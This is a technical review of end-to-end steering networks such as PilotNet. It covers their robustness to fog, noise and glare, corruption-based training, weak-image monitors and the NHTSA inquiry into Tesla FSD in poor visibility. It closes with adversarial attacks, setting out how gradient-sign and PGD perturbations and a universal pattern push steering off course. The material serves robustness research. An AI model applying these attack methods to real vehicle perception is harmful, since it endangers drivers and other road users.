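# Robustness of end-to-end steering networks to noisy and manipulated sensor input, and the gap in certifying them

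## How a camera image becomes a steering command, and what robustness means

An end-to-end steering network takes images from a car's camera and outputs a steering command. It learns the processing it needs from examples of driving, without separate hand-written programs to find lane markings, recognise other cars or plan a path. Because the image is its only input, anything that changes the image can change the steering. Accidental changes, such as those caused by sensor noise, fog or a dirty lens, are called corruptions. An adversarial perturbation is a change chosen to push the steering in a harmful direction. A network is robust to a given change if its command stays nearly the same. Machine-learning researchers, safety engineers and approval authorities use different tools to address how near is near enough and who has to be convinced of it, and they sometimes use the same words to mean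 different things.

The idea dates from 1989, when Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN, a tiny neural network that steered a vehicle on public roads. The modern reference point is PilotNet, which a group at the chip maker NVIDIA built in 2015 and 2016. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) described it under the project name DAVE-2. The name PilotNet came a year later in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017), which examined which parts of the picture the network uses to steer. PilotNet is now a historical model, but it is small enough that one can follow a single picture all the way through it.

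### One picture in, one number out

A camera behind the windscreen photographs the road. The software keeps only a wide strip below the horizon, since the sky has little bearing on where to steer. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a later version in which the strip covers a field of view 53° wide, with its top edge on the horizon, and is shrunk to 209 by 65 pixels. At about four pixels per degree, the full moon would be two pixels across, and a distant exit ramp is barely visible, which could make the predicted path swerve just before the ramp. When the researchers kept more detail in the distant part of the strip, the swerving stopped and the distance between failures in simulation rose by about half.

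In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) give their own PilotNet-class network a strip of 200 by 66 pixels, or 39,600 numbers at three values per pixel. PilotNet takes its input in YUV format, with one plane for brightness and two for colour. Its first layer normalises the values, rescaling them by a fixed rule that training does not change.

Five convolutional layers come next. A convolutional layer slides a small window of weights across its input and computes a weighted sum of the values under the window at each position. In PilotNet's first three convolutional layers, the window is 5 by 5 and moves two steps at a time, so each layer roughly halves the width and height. In the last two, it is 3 by 3 and moves one step at a time. Assuming no padding at the edges, a 200 by 66 input shrinks to grids of 98 by 31, 47 by 14, 22 by 5, 20 by 3 and finally 18 by 1.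 The final grid is a single row of 18 positions from left to right, each with a list of learned features, which is more or less what one would want for deciding how far to turn.

Three fully connected layers, in which every unit receives every value from the layer before, then reduce this row to one number. Bojarski and colleagues designed these layers to act as the controller, but they acknowledge that joint training prevents a clean division between image processing and steering. This makes it hard to check the two parts separately. The whole network has about 250,000 adjustable weights but 27 million connections, because the sliding windows reuse the same weights.

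The final number is 1/r, where r is the radius in metres of the circle the car should follow. A steering angle would tie the network to one vehicle, because a long car has to turn its wheels further than a short one to follow the same bend. The radius is infinite on a straight road, whereas its inverse passes smoothly through zero. A left-hand bend with a radius of 500 m gives −0.002, a straight road gives 0, and a right-hand bend of the same radius gives +0.002. On a fast road with gentle bends, the useful outputs therefore all lie within a few thousandths of zero.

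### Learning from a human driver

PilotNet learns to imitate human drivers from camera video recorded together with their steering. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the mean squared difference between its steering commands and the drivers'. By late March 2016 the group had collected about 72 hours of driving, mostly in central New Jersey, in sun, fog, snow and rain, both by day and at night. To train lane following, they kept only stretches where the driver stayed in lane, sampled ten frames a second, and included extra frames from bends to remove a bias towards driving straight.

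Competent drivers rarely point the car at the ditch, so their driving provides few examples of how to recover. A network trained only on well-centred views will eventually make a small steering error and receive a view unlike any in its training data. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a persistent weakness of imitation learning. The problem is usually called covariate shift. The network learns from situations the expert got into but, once deployed, has to handle those its own steering creates, and its errors compound.

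NVIDIA addressed this by adding training images that showed the view from a car off course. Two extra cameras, mounted to the left and right of the central one, recorded the road as it would look from a car that had drifted sideways. For other sideways shifts, and for a car rotated away from the correct heading, software warped the nearest camera's image to approximate the missing view. It then paired each warped image with a steering command that would return the car to the correct position and heading within two seconds. The rotations mattered as much as the shifts. In an early trial on a small wheeled robot, described in Bojarski and colleagues' 2020 retrospective, a network trained only on sideways shifts followed a bicycle path for a few tens of metres and then drifted off it. After the group added rotated images, the robot stayed on the path.

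This training deliberately makes the steering sensitive to where things are in the picture. In their 2017 study, Bojarski and colleagues marked the regions that most influenced the output (lane lines, the lower edges of parked cars, grass at the roadside) and shifted only those regions sideways in a sample of 200 images. The steering changed in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as when they shifted the entire picture. Shifting only the background had a much smaller effect. PilotNet has to respond to some pixel changes in order to steer, so robustness must mean ignoring only the changes that should not affect steering.

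### Testing on recordings, and testing in motion

There are two ways to score such a network. One is an open-loop test, which feeds it recorded images and compares each command with what the human driver did. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) scores two publicly available steering networks this way on 5,614 road images. It uses the mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between the predicted steering angle and the human one, on a scale where 1 stands for 25°. An error of 0.1 is therefore 2.5°, nearly as large as the 3° above which the study treats a steering angle as an actual bend in the road.

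In a closed-loop test the network's commands move the car, and the car's new position determines the next image. Errors can then build up, or cancel. NVIDIA's first closed-loop simulator worked from recorded video: it warped each frame to show the view from wherever the network had steered the virtual car, and it counted a human intervention whenever the car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre. From this the group computed an autonomy score, charging six seconds for each intervention:

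autonomy = (1 − number of interventions × 6 s / elapsed time) × 100%

Ten interventions in 600 seconds give a score of 90%, even though the car has drifted a metre off centre once a minute on average. On a typical real drive in 2016, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, which would be one intervention every five minutes by the simulator's formula. By 2020, the best version covered about 500 km of highway between human takeovers, using one camera and no map.

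Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) compared the two kinds of test in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* They found that large errors on recorded images always led to severe safety violations once the network was driving, but many violations in closed-loop driving did not show up in the open-loop results. They could find no situation in which open-loop testing was as accurate as closed-loop testing. A good open-loop score is therefore weak evidence that a network will drive safely.

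Networks can learn to exploit flaws in a closed-loop simulator. In mid-2019 NVIDIA's networks kept improving in the simulator while the real car became less stable. The cause was the image warping, which treats the world as flat and so distorts anything that stands up from the road, such as a pole. The distortion reveals how far the software has moved the viewpoint, and the networks had learned to steer by it. To measure the effect, the group drove the same stretch of motorway twice, once close to the left edge of the lane and once close to the right, and re-simulated both drives. An affected network follows the human's bias instead of keeping to the middle. On a scale where 100% means copying that bias exactly, networks often scored above 50%. Training on the centre of the lane instead of the human's path brought the figure below 5%. The group saw the effect even on artificial flat scenes,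 where the only clues were pixel-level traces that people cannot see. This sensitivity to invisible traces is also relevant to images altered on purpose.

Much of the research in this area uses CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on a game engine. CARLA renders what a car's camera would see and lets a network's commands drive the car. It can also render a scene from the same camera position in both clear weather and fog. Ghalan and colleagues needed such matched images, which a real drive cannot supply.

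### What has changed since PilotNet

"End-to-end" once described a network that turns camera pixels into steering commands. Guan and colleagues call the term overloaded, and it now covers any system whose learned parts are trained together for the final driving behaviour, even if the system also detects objects, draws a map and predicts traffic as intermediate steps. It is clearer to call this wider class "end-to-end driving systems" and to keep "steering network" for PilotNet and its close relatives.

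The most consequential change is that most current systems output a path, which a separate controller then follows, instead of a steering angle. PilotNet also switched to paths. Its developers explained that the path resulting from a given steering angle depends on the car, the road surface and the slope across the road, that a single angle doesn't specify where the car should go next, and that an angle is hard to combine with an obstacle detector. The 2020 version outputs seven candidate paths, for keeping the lane, changing it or taking a fork, and also predicts the lane boundaries. Unlike a steering angle alone, a path can be checked against those boundaries before the car moves.

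Driving networks also take more inputs now and have more parameters. Alpamayo 2 Super, a model for developers that NVIDIA announced in August 2026, takes video from up to seven cameras and returns a path with a written explanation of the manoeuvre. It is a vision-language-action model, which means it builds on a large model that handles both images and text. It has 34 billion parameters, about 136,000 times as many as the original PilotNet. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents a much smaller open, camera-only driving policy, but its 68 million parameters are still about 270 times as many as PilotNet's. Methods that compute proved bounds need more computation as networks grow, and Ghalan and colleagues shrank their networks specifically to make the proofs feasible. The systems that manufacturers are now developing are therefore becoming less like the ones mathematicians can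 say most about.

Most end-to-end systems still learn by imitating human driving logs, as Wang (2026) notes in *DriveZero*. Wang offers an alternative in which a teacher program learns by trial and error in simulated traffic, and a camera-only network then imitates the teacher. KE:SAI lists the copycat problem, in which a policy learns to continue whatever it was just doing instead of responding to the scene, among the main difficulties of training. A network with this fault might look stable under image noise because it makes little use of the image.

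Information about the systems in cars on the road comes mostly from their makers. The Japanese trade site @IT, in *生成AI×自動運転で注目のTesla・Waymo・NVIDIA 各社が目指す「フィジカルAI」は何が違うのか* (2026), gives Tesla's Full Self-Driving from version 12 onwards as the leading example of an end-to-end system, based on Elon Musk's 2023 statement that a neural network trained on video clips had replaced some 300,000 lines of hand-written code. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, was not using an end-to-end system in its fleet as of June 2026. It trains separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. Its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov has called the single-network approach easy to start with but quite inadequate for full autonomy at scale, though the company is researching its own end-to-end model, EMMA. NVIDIA's Alpamayo is due to appear first in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. Judging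 by the in-car design NVIDIA described at an industry summit in September 2026, as reported by 日経ビジネス電子版 Special in *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート AI技術の開発から社会実装 サプライチェーンの変化まで* (2026), the learned model will run alongside a conventional driving program, and an arbitration layer will choose between their paths. The learned model in the car will have about 2 billion parameters.

### Robustness when the output is a number

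PilotNet's weather problems began early. Before a public demonstration in Las Vegas in January 2017 the group tuned it on the demonstration course during a rainy spell, and when the sun came out its driving got worse. The 2016 paper had already closed by asking for ways to verify robustness as well as to improve it. To verify something one needs a definition, and the standard one is short. Write f for the network, x for an image and S(x) for the perturbation set, the collection of altered images for which one wants a guarantee. The network is robust at x, with tolerance τ, if

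|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ τ for every x′ in S(x).

Robustness in image classification can be defined without a tolerance τ. A classifier reports the label with the highest score, so its answer changes only when another label's score becomes the highest. A steering command shifts slightly with almost any change to the pixels, so the definition of robustness is incomplete until someone chooses τ, based on the lane width, the speed and how long the error lasts. For a system that outputs a path, they must also decide how to measure the distance between two paths.

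The definition compares the network with itself, not with correct driving. A network that always outputs zero satisfies it perfectly but cannot follow a bend. Ghalan and colleagues measure the steering in fog or darkness against the same network's steering on the clear image. They state that the clear image is a reference, not ground truth, and rely on separate drives in clear conditions to show that the network can steer at all.

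The choice of S(x) also matters a great deal. Researchers often choose a norm ball, the set of all images within a fixed distance of x, for mathematical convenience. But a ball wide enough to include a night-time version of the scene also includes many images that no camera could produce. It may also include images in which the road bends the other way, where a robust network would be dangerous because its steering would barely change.

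Papers report at least three different quantities under the name of robustness. One is the average error under corruption: add noise or fog to many test images and see how far the commands drift on the whole. This describes typical behaviour, and a rare catastrophic frame can vanish in the mean. Another is the worst error that an attack can find, where a search procedure looks for the most harmful x′ in S(x). The search may miss something worse, so its result is a lower limit on the true worst case. The last is a proved bound, a range that the output cannot leave for any image in the set. The calculation behind it uses approximations that err on the safe side, which means that the range may be wider than the truth and never narrower. For one image and one perturbation set the last two line up as follows:

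error found by attack ≤ true worst-case error ≤ proved bound

The network is not robust if the attack produces an error above the tolerance, and it is robust if the proved bound on the error is below the tolerance. If the tolerance falls between the two, the network's robustness is still unknown, and a failed proof is not evidence of a fault. The average error under corruption is not part of this comparison.

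Nadella, Barua and colleagues (2022) report in *Enhancing Accuracy and Robustness of Steering Angle Prediction with Attention Mechanism* that a change to the network's architecture improves robustness by up to about 54% for one of their networks. This figure is the drop in mean squared error under a standard attack, from 5.853 to 2.695, with angles in radians. Taking square roots, the typical error falls from about 139° to about 94°, compared with 13° for the undisturbed network. The improvement is real, but neither version would keep a car on the road under this attack. The mean squared error is also an average over images of the errors that one attack found, so it puts no upper limit on how large the error can be.

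The word "certified" is even more confusing because it has two meanings. In the literature on neural-network verification, a network is certified when its proved bound stays under the chosen threshold. The certificate is a mathematical proof about one set of weights and one perturbation set, and issuing it requires no official authority. In vehicle regulation, certification means that an authority permits the sale of a vehicle type after tests and audits, which Europe and many other places call type approval. Ghalan and colleagues warn that their certificates are "not meant in the regulatory sense" and do not approve any vehicle for road use. They suggest using the certificates as one item of evidence in a safety case, a developer's structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

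## What noise, weather and camera faults do to the steering angle

Between the road and the steering network lie the air, a windscreen, a lens, a sensor and image-processing software. Any of them can change the picture. Fog dims the light arriving from the road and adds a pale glow of its own, which a standard model writes, for each pixel, as

v′ = t·v + (1 − t)·A, with t = e^(−βd)

Here v is the pixel's value in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, β is the fog's density, and d is the distance to whatever the pixel shows. The factor t is also the fraction of contrast that remains. If half the contrast remains at 50 m, only a quarter remains at 100 m, so the distant lane markings, which give the earliest notice of a bend, fade first.

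Glare from a low sun can push sensor pixels to their maximum reading, and no later processing can recover the detail lost there. At night, too little light reaches the sensor. Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that collects N of them on average fluctuates by about √N, which is 1% of the signal for 10,000 photons and 10% for 100. Brightening a dark image brightens this noise too. Dirt and water drops blur part of the view, a badly calibrated lens bends straight lines, and vibration smears the whole frame. The software can then set the wrong exposure or colour balance for the scene, and may discard fine detail to compress the image.

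### Why a dim picture can be worse than a noisy one

Training constrains a network's output only on images like those in its training data. The network still outputs a steering angle for other images, but training did not constrain that angle. For example, a unit in a convolutional layer that responds to lane lines computes a weighted sum of pixel values, adds a constant learned in training and, in many networks, outputs zero if the total is negative. If the sum is 10 on a clear day and the constant is −6, the unit outputs 4. Halving the brightness reduces the total to 5 − 6 = −1, so the unit outputs zero although the line is still plainly visible. The next layer then receives a pattern that no clear road produced. PilotNet's normalisation does not correct this, because it applies the same fixed rule to dark and bright pictures.

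Random noise is often less harmful than a uniform shift in pixel values, because errors in neighbouring pixels partly cancel. PilotNet's first window covers 5 by 5 pixels in three planes, or 75 values. If the weights are equal, shifting every value by the same amount moves the sum by 75 times that amount, while independent errors of the same typical size move it by only about √75, or nearly 9, times. This estimate fits the measurements, but it is only a rough guide because real weights are not equal, and a unit whose weights sum to zero does not respond to a uniform shift.

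In *Gradient-Free Adversarial Training Against Image Corruption for Learning-based Steering*, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2021, Shen, Zheng and colleagues used software to corrupt real recordings in nine ways. Their main network was PilotNet, and the recordings came from Audi, Honda, Waymo and a hobbyist collection called SullyChen. Three of the corruptions were blur, random noise and lens distortion. The other six each shifted one colour channel: red, green, blue, hue, saturation or brightness. For a channel with values between a and b, they replaced each value v with αa + (1 − α)v to darken it or αb + (1 − α)v to lighten it. The lightening formula is the fog equation with every object at the same distance.

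Their score, mean accuracy, is the share of commands that fall within a given distance of the human driver's angle, averaged over six distances (1.5, 3, 7.5, 15, 30 and 75). The score is lenient, since a network that was wrong by 10 on every image would still get 50%. The table gives mean accuracy on SullyChen at the mildest and strongest levels of each corruption for two networks, a baseline trained only on the original images and one trained by the method described below.

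| Corruption | Baseline, mildest | Baseline, strongest | Corruption-trained, mildest | Corruption-trained, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 88.3% | 73.2% | 89.7% | 79.4% |
| Blur | 88.2% | 73.3% | 90.6% | 88.6% |
| Lens distortion | 88.6% | 49.2% | 90.3% | 83.3% |
| Lower brightness | 88.5% | 52.6% | 90.7% | 87.8% |
| Higher brightness | 88.4% | 39.4% | 90.5% | 76.4% |
| JPEG compression* | 88.4% | 82.2% | 90.1% | 90.0% |
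| Motion blur* | 76.4% | 60.3% | 88.0% | 78.5% |
| Snow* | 62.8% | 55.3% | 87.1% | 76.7% |
| Fog* | 58.7% | 48.1% | 77.4% | 56.1% |

*Absent from the training of both networks.

The strongest levels are unrealistic as driving conditions. The top noise level has a standard deviation of 200 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the top brightness levels set every pixel to the same brightness. The moderate levels are more informative. Darkening the image by a fifth cut the baseline's mean accuracy to 69.4%, while noise with a standard deviation of 50, which makes a picture look terrible to a person, left it at 86.0%. Compression hardly affected accuracy, but even the mildest simulated fog severely reduced it.

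### Putting fog and noise on one scale

Comparing corruptions fairly is awkward, because a blur of 3 pixels and a darkening of 20% have no common unit. Shen and colleagues used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far apart two collections of images are. A separate network, already trained to recognise objects, turns each image into a list of features. With μ₁ and μ₂ as the average feature lists of the two collections and Σ₁ and Σ₂ as their covariance matrices, the distance is

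FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

They then defined sensitivity as the change in mean accuracy per unit of FID between the clean and corrupted collections. On this scale, steering is most sensitive to brightness and least sensitive to blur and noise. It is also more sensitive to changes in the colour channels as a group than to blur, noise and distortion. Darkening and lightening the same channel have different effects at the same FID. They note that images from real driving more often have an FID below about 50.

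One weakness of the scale is that it depends on what an object-recognition network responds to. A small shift of the lane lines might barely affect that network's output and still matter a great deal for steering. The scale is therefore reasonable for choosing test levels, but less so for ranking dangers.

### Training on the worst version of each corruption

One remedy is to add corrupted images to the training data, keeping the human driver's steering angle as the right answer, but it is hard to choose how strong the corruption should be. Adversarial training, which a later section covers, usually follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the error fastest. This gradient is hard to obtain for some corruptions, such as lens distortion, so Shen and colleagues instead tried a short list of corruption levels.

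For each corruption, they kept five of ten candidate strengths, always including the weakest and strongest. They chose the three in between to make the smallest gap between neighbouring levels as large as possible. A gap is the difference in mean accuracy plus the difference in FID, rescaled by the largest FID. This puts more levels where accuracy drops steeply. Five levels worked better than three, and eight took longer without making the network more robust. Since each of the six colour channels can go darker or lighter, there are 75 corrupted copies of the dataset.

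Training then proceeds in rounds. At the start of each round, the researchers test the current network on every copy and pick, for each of the nine corruptions, the level with the lowest accuracy. They then train the network for a while on those nine copies mixed with the original images. As the network improves on heavy darkening, for example, another level becomes its worst and replaces it in the mixture. A final stage trains on clean images alone and stops if overall accuracy starts to fall. The full version also gives the network a Fourier transform of the image, which shows how much fine and coarse detail the image contains and helps with blur and noise.

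The paper reports improvements of up to 87% on mixed corruptions and 77% on unseen ones. Each figure is the single best result on the Audi recordings, in percentage points. The best result for one corruption at a time was 97.6 points, which is only possible if the baseline had scored below 2.5%. At least 85% of the baseline's commands must then have been off by 75 or more. These maximum gains mostly reflect how badly the baseline performed.

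The average gains are more modest but still good. With PilotNet, the average gain on unseen corruptions ranged from 6.7 points on the smaller Honda set to 32.7 on Audi. On SullyChen, the full method gained 23.9 points on single corruptions, 22.1 on mixtures and 13.8 on unseen ones, and accuracy on clean images rose by 2.1. Training on all the corrupted copies at once, without selection, gained 20.0, 12.0 and 7.9. The method with selection but without the Fourier transform gained 20.7, 17.7 and 9.1. Most of the benefit on single corruptions therefore comes from training on corrupted images. Selection helps mainly on mixtures, which matter because conditions such as a wet lens at dusk combine two corruptions. On unseen corruptions, selection adds only about one point and the Fourier transform nearly five.

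Larger networks benefited less. A 152-layer network started from a higher baseline on the Honda recordings. It gained between 5 and 8 points on the three kinds of corrupted test and lost about one point on clean images. A network from the driver-assistance company Comma.ai gained an average of 0.7 points on mixtures.

There are reasons to discount the absolute scores. The SullyChen images come from a continuous drive sampled five times a second, and the researchers split them at random into training and test sets, so many test images must have a near-duplicate in the training set from a fraction of a second earlier or later. One odd result in the table adds to this concern. At the strongest darkening, every pixel has a brightness of 10 out of 255, which a person would see as an almost black rectangle, yet the corruption-trained network still scores 87.8%. Hue and saturation survive in that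 image, so the network may have learned to steer by colour. It may also be recognising places from the training set. The paper gives no error bars, and all its tests are open-loop, so they don't show whether the car would have stayed in its lane.

The trained network still fails most clearly in fog. It gained almost 19 points in the lightest fog but only 8 in the heaviest, where it scored 56.1%. Training on uniformly lightened images carried over poorly, possibly because they do not reproduce how fog reduces contrast with distance.

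### Testing without a correct answer for every image

Shen and colleagues averaged over whole collections of images, which hides how much the damage varies from one image to another. Earlier work from software testing looks at individual images. DeepTest, a tool that Tian, Pei, Jana and Ray introduced in 2018, uses metamorphic testing, which does not require knowing the ideal steering angle for a rainy version of a scene. Because rain does not move the road, the steering command should stay about the same, and a large change signals an error.

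Checking that the steering angle stays "about where it was" requires a numerical tolerance. *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations* (Zhong, Tian and Ray, 2020) adopts DeepTest's rule, which sets the allowed error at λ times the network's own mean squared error on unaltered images, and uses λ = 3 for its main results. If the rule applies to the squared error, the only reading in which the units match, it tolerates commands up to √3, or about 1.7, times as far off as the network typically is in clear conditions. A network that steers badly in good weather therefore gets a wider tolerance in bad weather, and the tolerance does not depend on the width of the lane.

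Their images came from three tracks in the Udacity driving simulator, with 37,888 for training and 9,427 for evaluation. They tested three ready-made networks, DAVE-2 (the original PilotNet) and Epoch and Chauffeur, two entries from a public steering competition. For each image they generated altered versions, half with heavy rain and half with fog of random strength. They called an image weak if fewer than 75% of its versions, counting the original, passed the test.

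Epoch handled some images correctly when they were unaltered, but 45.8% of those images were weak. An ordinary test on clear images would have counted these weak images as successes. The rain and fog were software effects laid over simulator images, so the figure is a poor guide to how often real rain would cause an error.

### Alarms for images the network may get wrong

If weak images are common, a warning while the car is moving would be useful. Zhong and colleagues built a detector to provide one. It passes the values in the steering network's second-to-last layer to a small classifier trained on images already labelled weak or strong. Readers can calculate how well it did on each network from the published counts.

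| Network | Share of images that are weak | Weak images detected | False alarms on strong images | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur | 17% | 36% | 7% | 50% |
| DAVE-2 | 23% | 45% | 6% | 68% |
| Epoch | 59% | 78% | 29% | 80% |

On DAVE-2, the detector misses more than half the weak images and has a false-alarm rate of 6%. At ten frames a second, that rate would average one false alarm about every 1.7 seconds on a road where nothing is wrong. Neighbouring frames resemble each other, so in practice, alarms would come in bursts, and a usable monitor would have to wait for several in a row. At 108 km/h, the car travels 30 metres during each second of waiting.

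An alarm here means that adding rain or fog to the scene would probably upset the steering. It does not mean that the current image is foggy or the current command wrong. SelfOracle, a monitor developed by Stocco and colleagues, whose simulator recordings Zhong's group reused, checks more directly whether the image is unfamiliar. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs it. Because the autoencoder is trained only on ordinary driving, it reconstructs ordinary scenes well and strange ones badly, and a large reconstruction error triggers the alarm. Setting the threshold means trading missed detections against false alarms. An unfamiliar image is also not necessarily a dangerous one, since a steering network may cope with a strange sky or fail on a road that looks normal.

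An alarm also doesn't supply a better steering angle. A car with a driver can warn them and hand back control, but this takes time and assumes that they are watching the road. A driverless car can slow down, though stopping in fog on a motorway is also risky. It could also switch to a second driving program, like the conventional one that NVIDIA plans to run beside its learned model, but a backup that relies on the same camera would receive the same blurred images. Radar would be more useful because fog and glare affect it much less.

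### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

Experiments like these need the network itself, or at least a way to feed it chosen images. Outsiders have neither for Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), so the public evidence about how it performs in poor visibility comes largely from crashes. FSD is a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates but requires the driver to supervise it. In mid-2021 Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone, and added software meant to detect when the cameras' view had become too poor.

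The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October 2024 after four reported crashes. Its opening notice, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), described the suspected problem as a failure of the system's engineering controls to react appropriately to reduced visibility. By the time NHTSA closed this preliminary stage on 18 March 2026, it had narrowed the suspected problem to the monitor's failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026).

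By then the count had reached nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA found that in the crashes it had reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's records revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla started work on an update to the detection software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. Tesla concluded that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. The true number of crashes may be higher, because gaps in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports that NHTSA is examining six more crashes for a possible connection.

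The case is now an engineering analysis, which follows a preliminary evaluation that suggests the problem may be real, but is not a finding that a defect exists. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, from October 2026, estimates that the case covers 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2,410,002 when it opened.

The agency's questions to Tesla show what data is needed to judge such a monitor. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July with a reply due by 12 August, the agency asked for the true and false alarm counts of two versions of the detection software, and the thresholds at which they trigger. It also asked how long the system took to recognise an obstruction after it came into view, and how long after that any alert came. It asked about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its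 chime. It also asked whether changes made since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking had caused the software to miss more real cases. The simulator studies involve the same trade-off between false alarms and missed cases, but here the limit on false alarms is how many drivers will tolerate.

The public may learn little of the answer. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, nearly all of the 55 documents on the agency's page for the investigation either were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

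The case is some evidence that the old weakness persists in a current product. Based on crashes on real roads and Tesla's own files, the regulator states that the performance of the company's camera-based system degrades significantly in glare and airborne obscurants. It does not give a rate, and nine crashes among millions of vehicles are hard to interpret without the distance driven in poor visibility. The monthly mileage that NHTSA requested is not broken down by weather. The case also provides almost no evidence about steering angles, because the documented failures are undetected vehicles and late warnings. The investigation covers every version of FSD, including those from before Tesla replaced its hand-written driving code with a neural network. NHTSA has asked for the software version in each crash, but until those are public, outsiders cannot tell how many of the nine involved an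 end-to-end system.

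## Image changes computed to mislead the network

Random noise does limited harm because the effects of the individual pixel changes on the steering command mostly cancel. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and uses them to compute how changing each pixel shifts the command, then alters the image so that all the shifts are in the same direction. The alteration can be too faint to see. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights and must either learn from the network's outputs for chosen images or compute the alteration on a substitute network, in which case it may not work on the real one.

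### How thousands of tiny changes add up

Let n be the number of values in the picture, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and let δᵢ be the change to value i. Close to the original picture, the command responds almost in proportion:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Here gᵢ is the gradient at value i, the rate at which the command rises as that value rises. Suppose the attacker may change each value by at most ε. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ is +ε where the gradient is positive and −ε where it is negative, and it then equals ε|gᵢ|. The largest possible shift is therefore

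ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014 for image classifiers, makes this change in a single step.

A 200 by 66 picture has 39,600 values. If ε is 1/255, one brightness step in an ordinary digital image, and every gradient has size 0.001, changing one value by ε moves the command by only 0.000004. Changing all of them, each in the direction that pushes the command the same way, moves it by 39,600 × 0.001 / 255 ≈ 0.155, or 3.9° if a command of 1 stands for 25°. If coin tosses set the directions instead, the typical shift is about 0.001 × √39,600 / 255 ≈ 0.0008, or 0.02°, by the same square-root rule as for noise in PilotNet's first window. The computed pattern has about 199 times the effect of the random one, although both change every value by one step.

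Passing a noise test is therefore weak evidence that a network can withstand attacks. In the example, the worst case is a shift 199 standard deviations from the mean. A tester who tried a million random patterns could expect the largest shift to be about five standard deviations, a fortieth of the worst case. Stronger noise doesn't help much, because it would have to change each value by 199 steps out of 255 before its typical effect matched that of changing each value by one well-chosen step.

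The example is simplified. Real gradients are unequal, and the ratio is Σ|gᵢ| / √(Σgᵢ²), which reaches √n only if all the gradients are equal in size. If a tenth of the values had equal gradients and the rest had none, as might roughly happen in a network that steers by lane lines and road edges, the ratio would be 63. Values already at 0 or 1 can move only one way. More importantly, the gradients change as the picture changes, because units inside the network switch on and off, so the right direction for the first small step may be wrong for the next. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a stronger attack, takes many small steps, recomputes the gradients after each, and pulls any value that has moved further than ε back to that limit.

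### Attacks on steering networks

In *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?*, Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues (2019) presented what they believed was the first attack of this kind on a network that predicts a steering angle. For each of 100 road images, they searched for a change that was small overall but made the Epoch network's squared error large. The error rose 2.4-fold on the median image, more than 20-fold on a tenth of the images, and 69-fold at most.

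This is less alarming when expressed in degrees. The largest squared error under attack was 0.014, which corresponds to about 3°, and in the paper's example the angle moves from −4.25° to −2.25°. When the task was reduced to a choice between left, straight and right, an attack could force any answer on Epoch with a change averaging less than one brightness step per value. Complete success on a bigger network modelled on PilotNet took a change nearly 150 times as large, which by the paper's scaling is over half the full brightness range.

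In *Adversarial Driving*, Wu, Yunas and colleagues (2021) trained a PilotNet-style network on about 8,000 images from the Udacity simulator, then altered each camera image before it reached the network as the simulated car drove. The correct steering angle is not known in advance on a live drive, so the attack uses the gradient-sign formula to push the network's output up (to steer right) or down (to steer left).

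With ε = 1, the average steering deviation over 800 attacks was 0.478, on a scale from −1 for left to 1 for right. Random noise of the same strength produced a deviation of 0.002, about 239 times smaller, which is the sort of gap the simple calculation predicts. Under attack, the car left the road within seconds. A laptop processor could alter 20 to 30 frames a second, fast enough to carry out the attack live.

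The measurements also show that the straight-line approximation fails by ε = 1. The average deviation was 0.145 at ε = 0.1, so a proportional response would have given 1.45 at ε = 1, three times what Wu and colleagues measured. The paper doesn't give a unit for ε, but it is most plausibly brightness steps out of 255. If so, the paper's stated cap on visibility can't be right, because it limits the overall length of the perturbation to 0.03, and changing all 153,600 values by one step already gives a length of 1.5.

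That attack needs a new gradient for every frame. Wu and colleagues' second attack is image-agnostic. It uses recorded drives to build one fixed pattern and adds it to every frame. It caused an average deviation of 0.111 at ε = 1 and only 0.128 at ε = 8, because a stronger pattern shifts the steering the wrong way on some frames. The car became hard to control at sharp corners.

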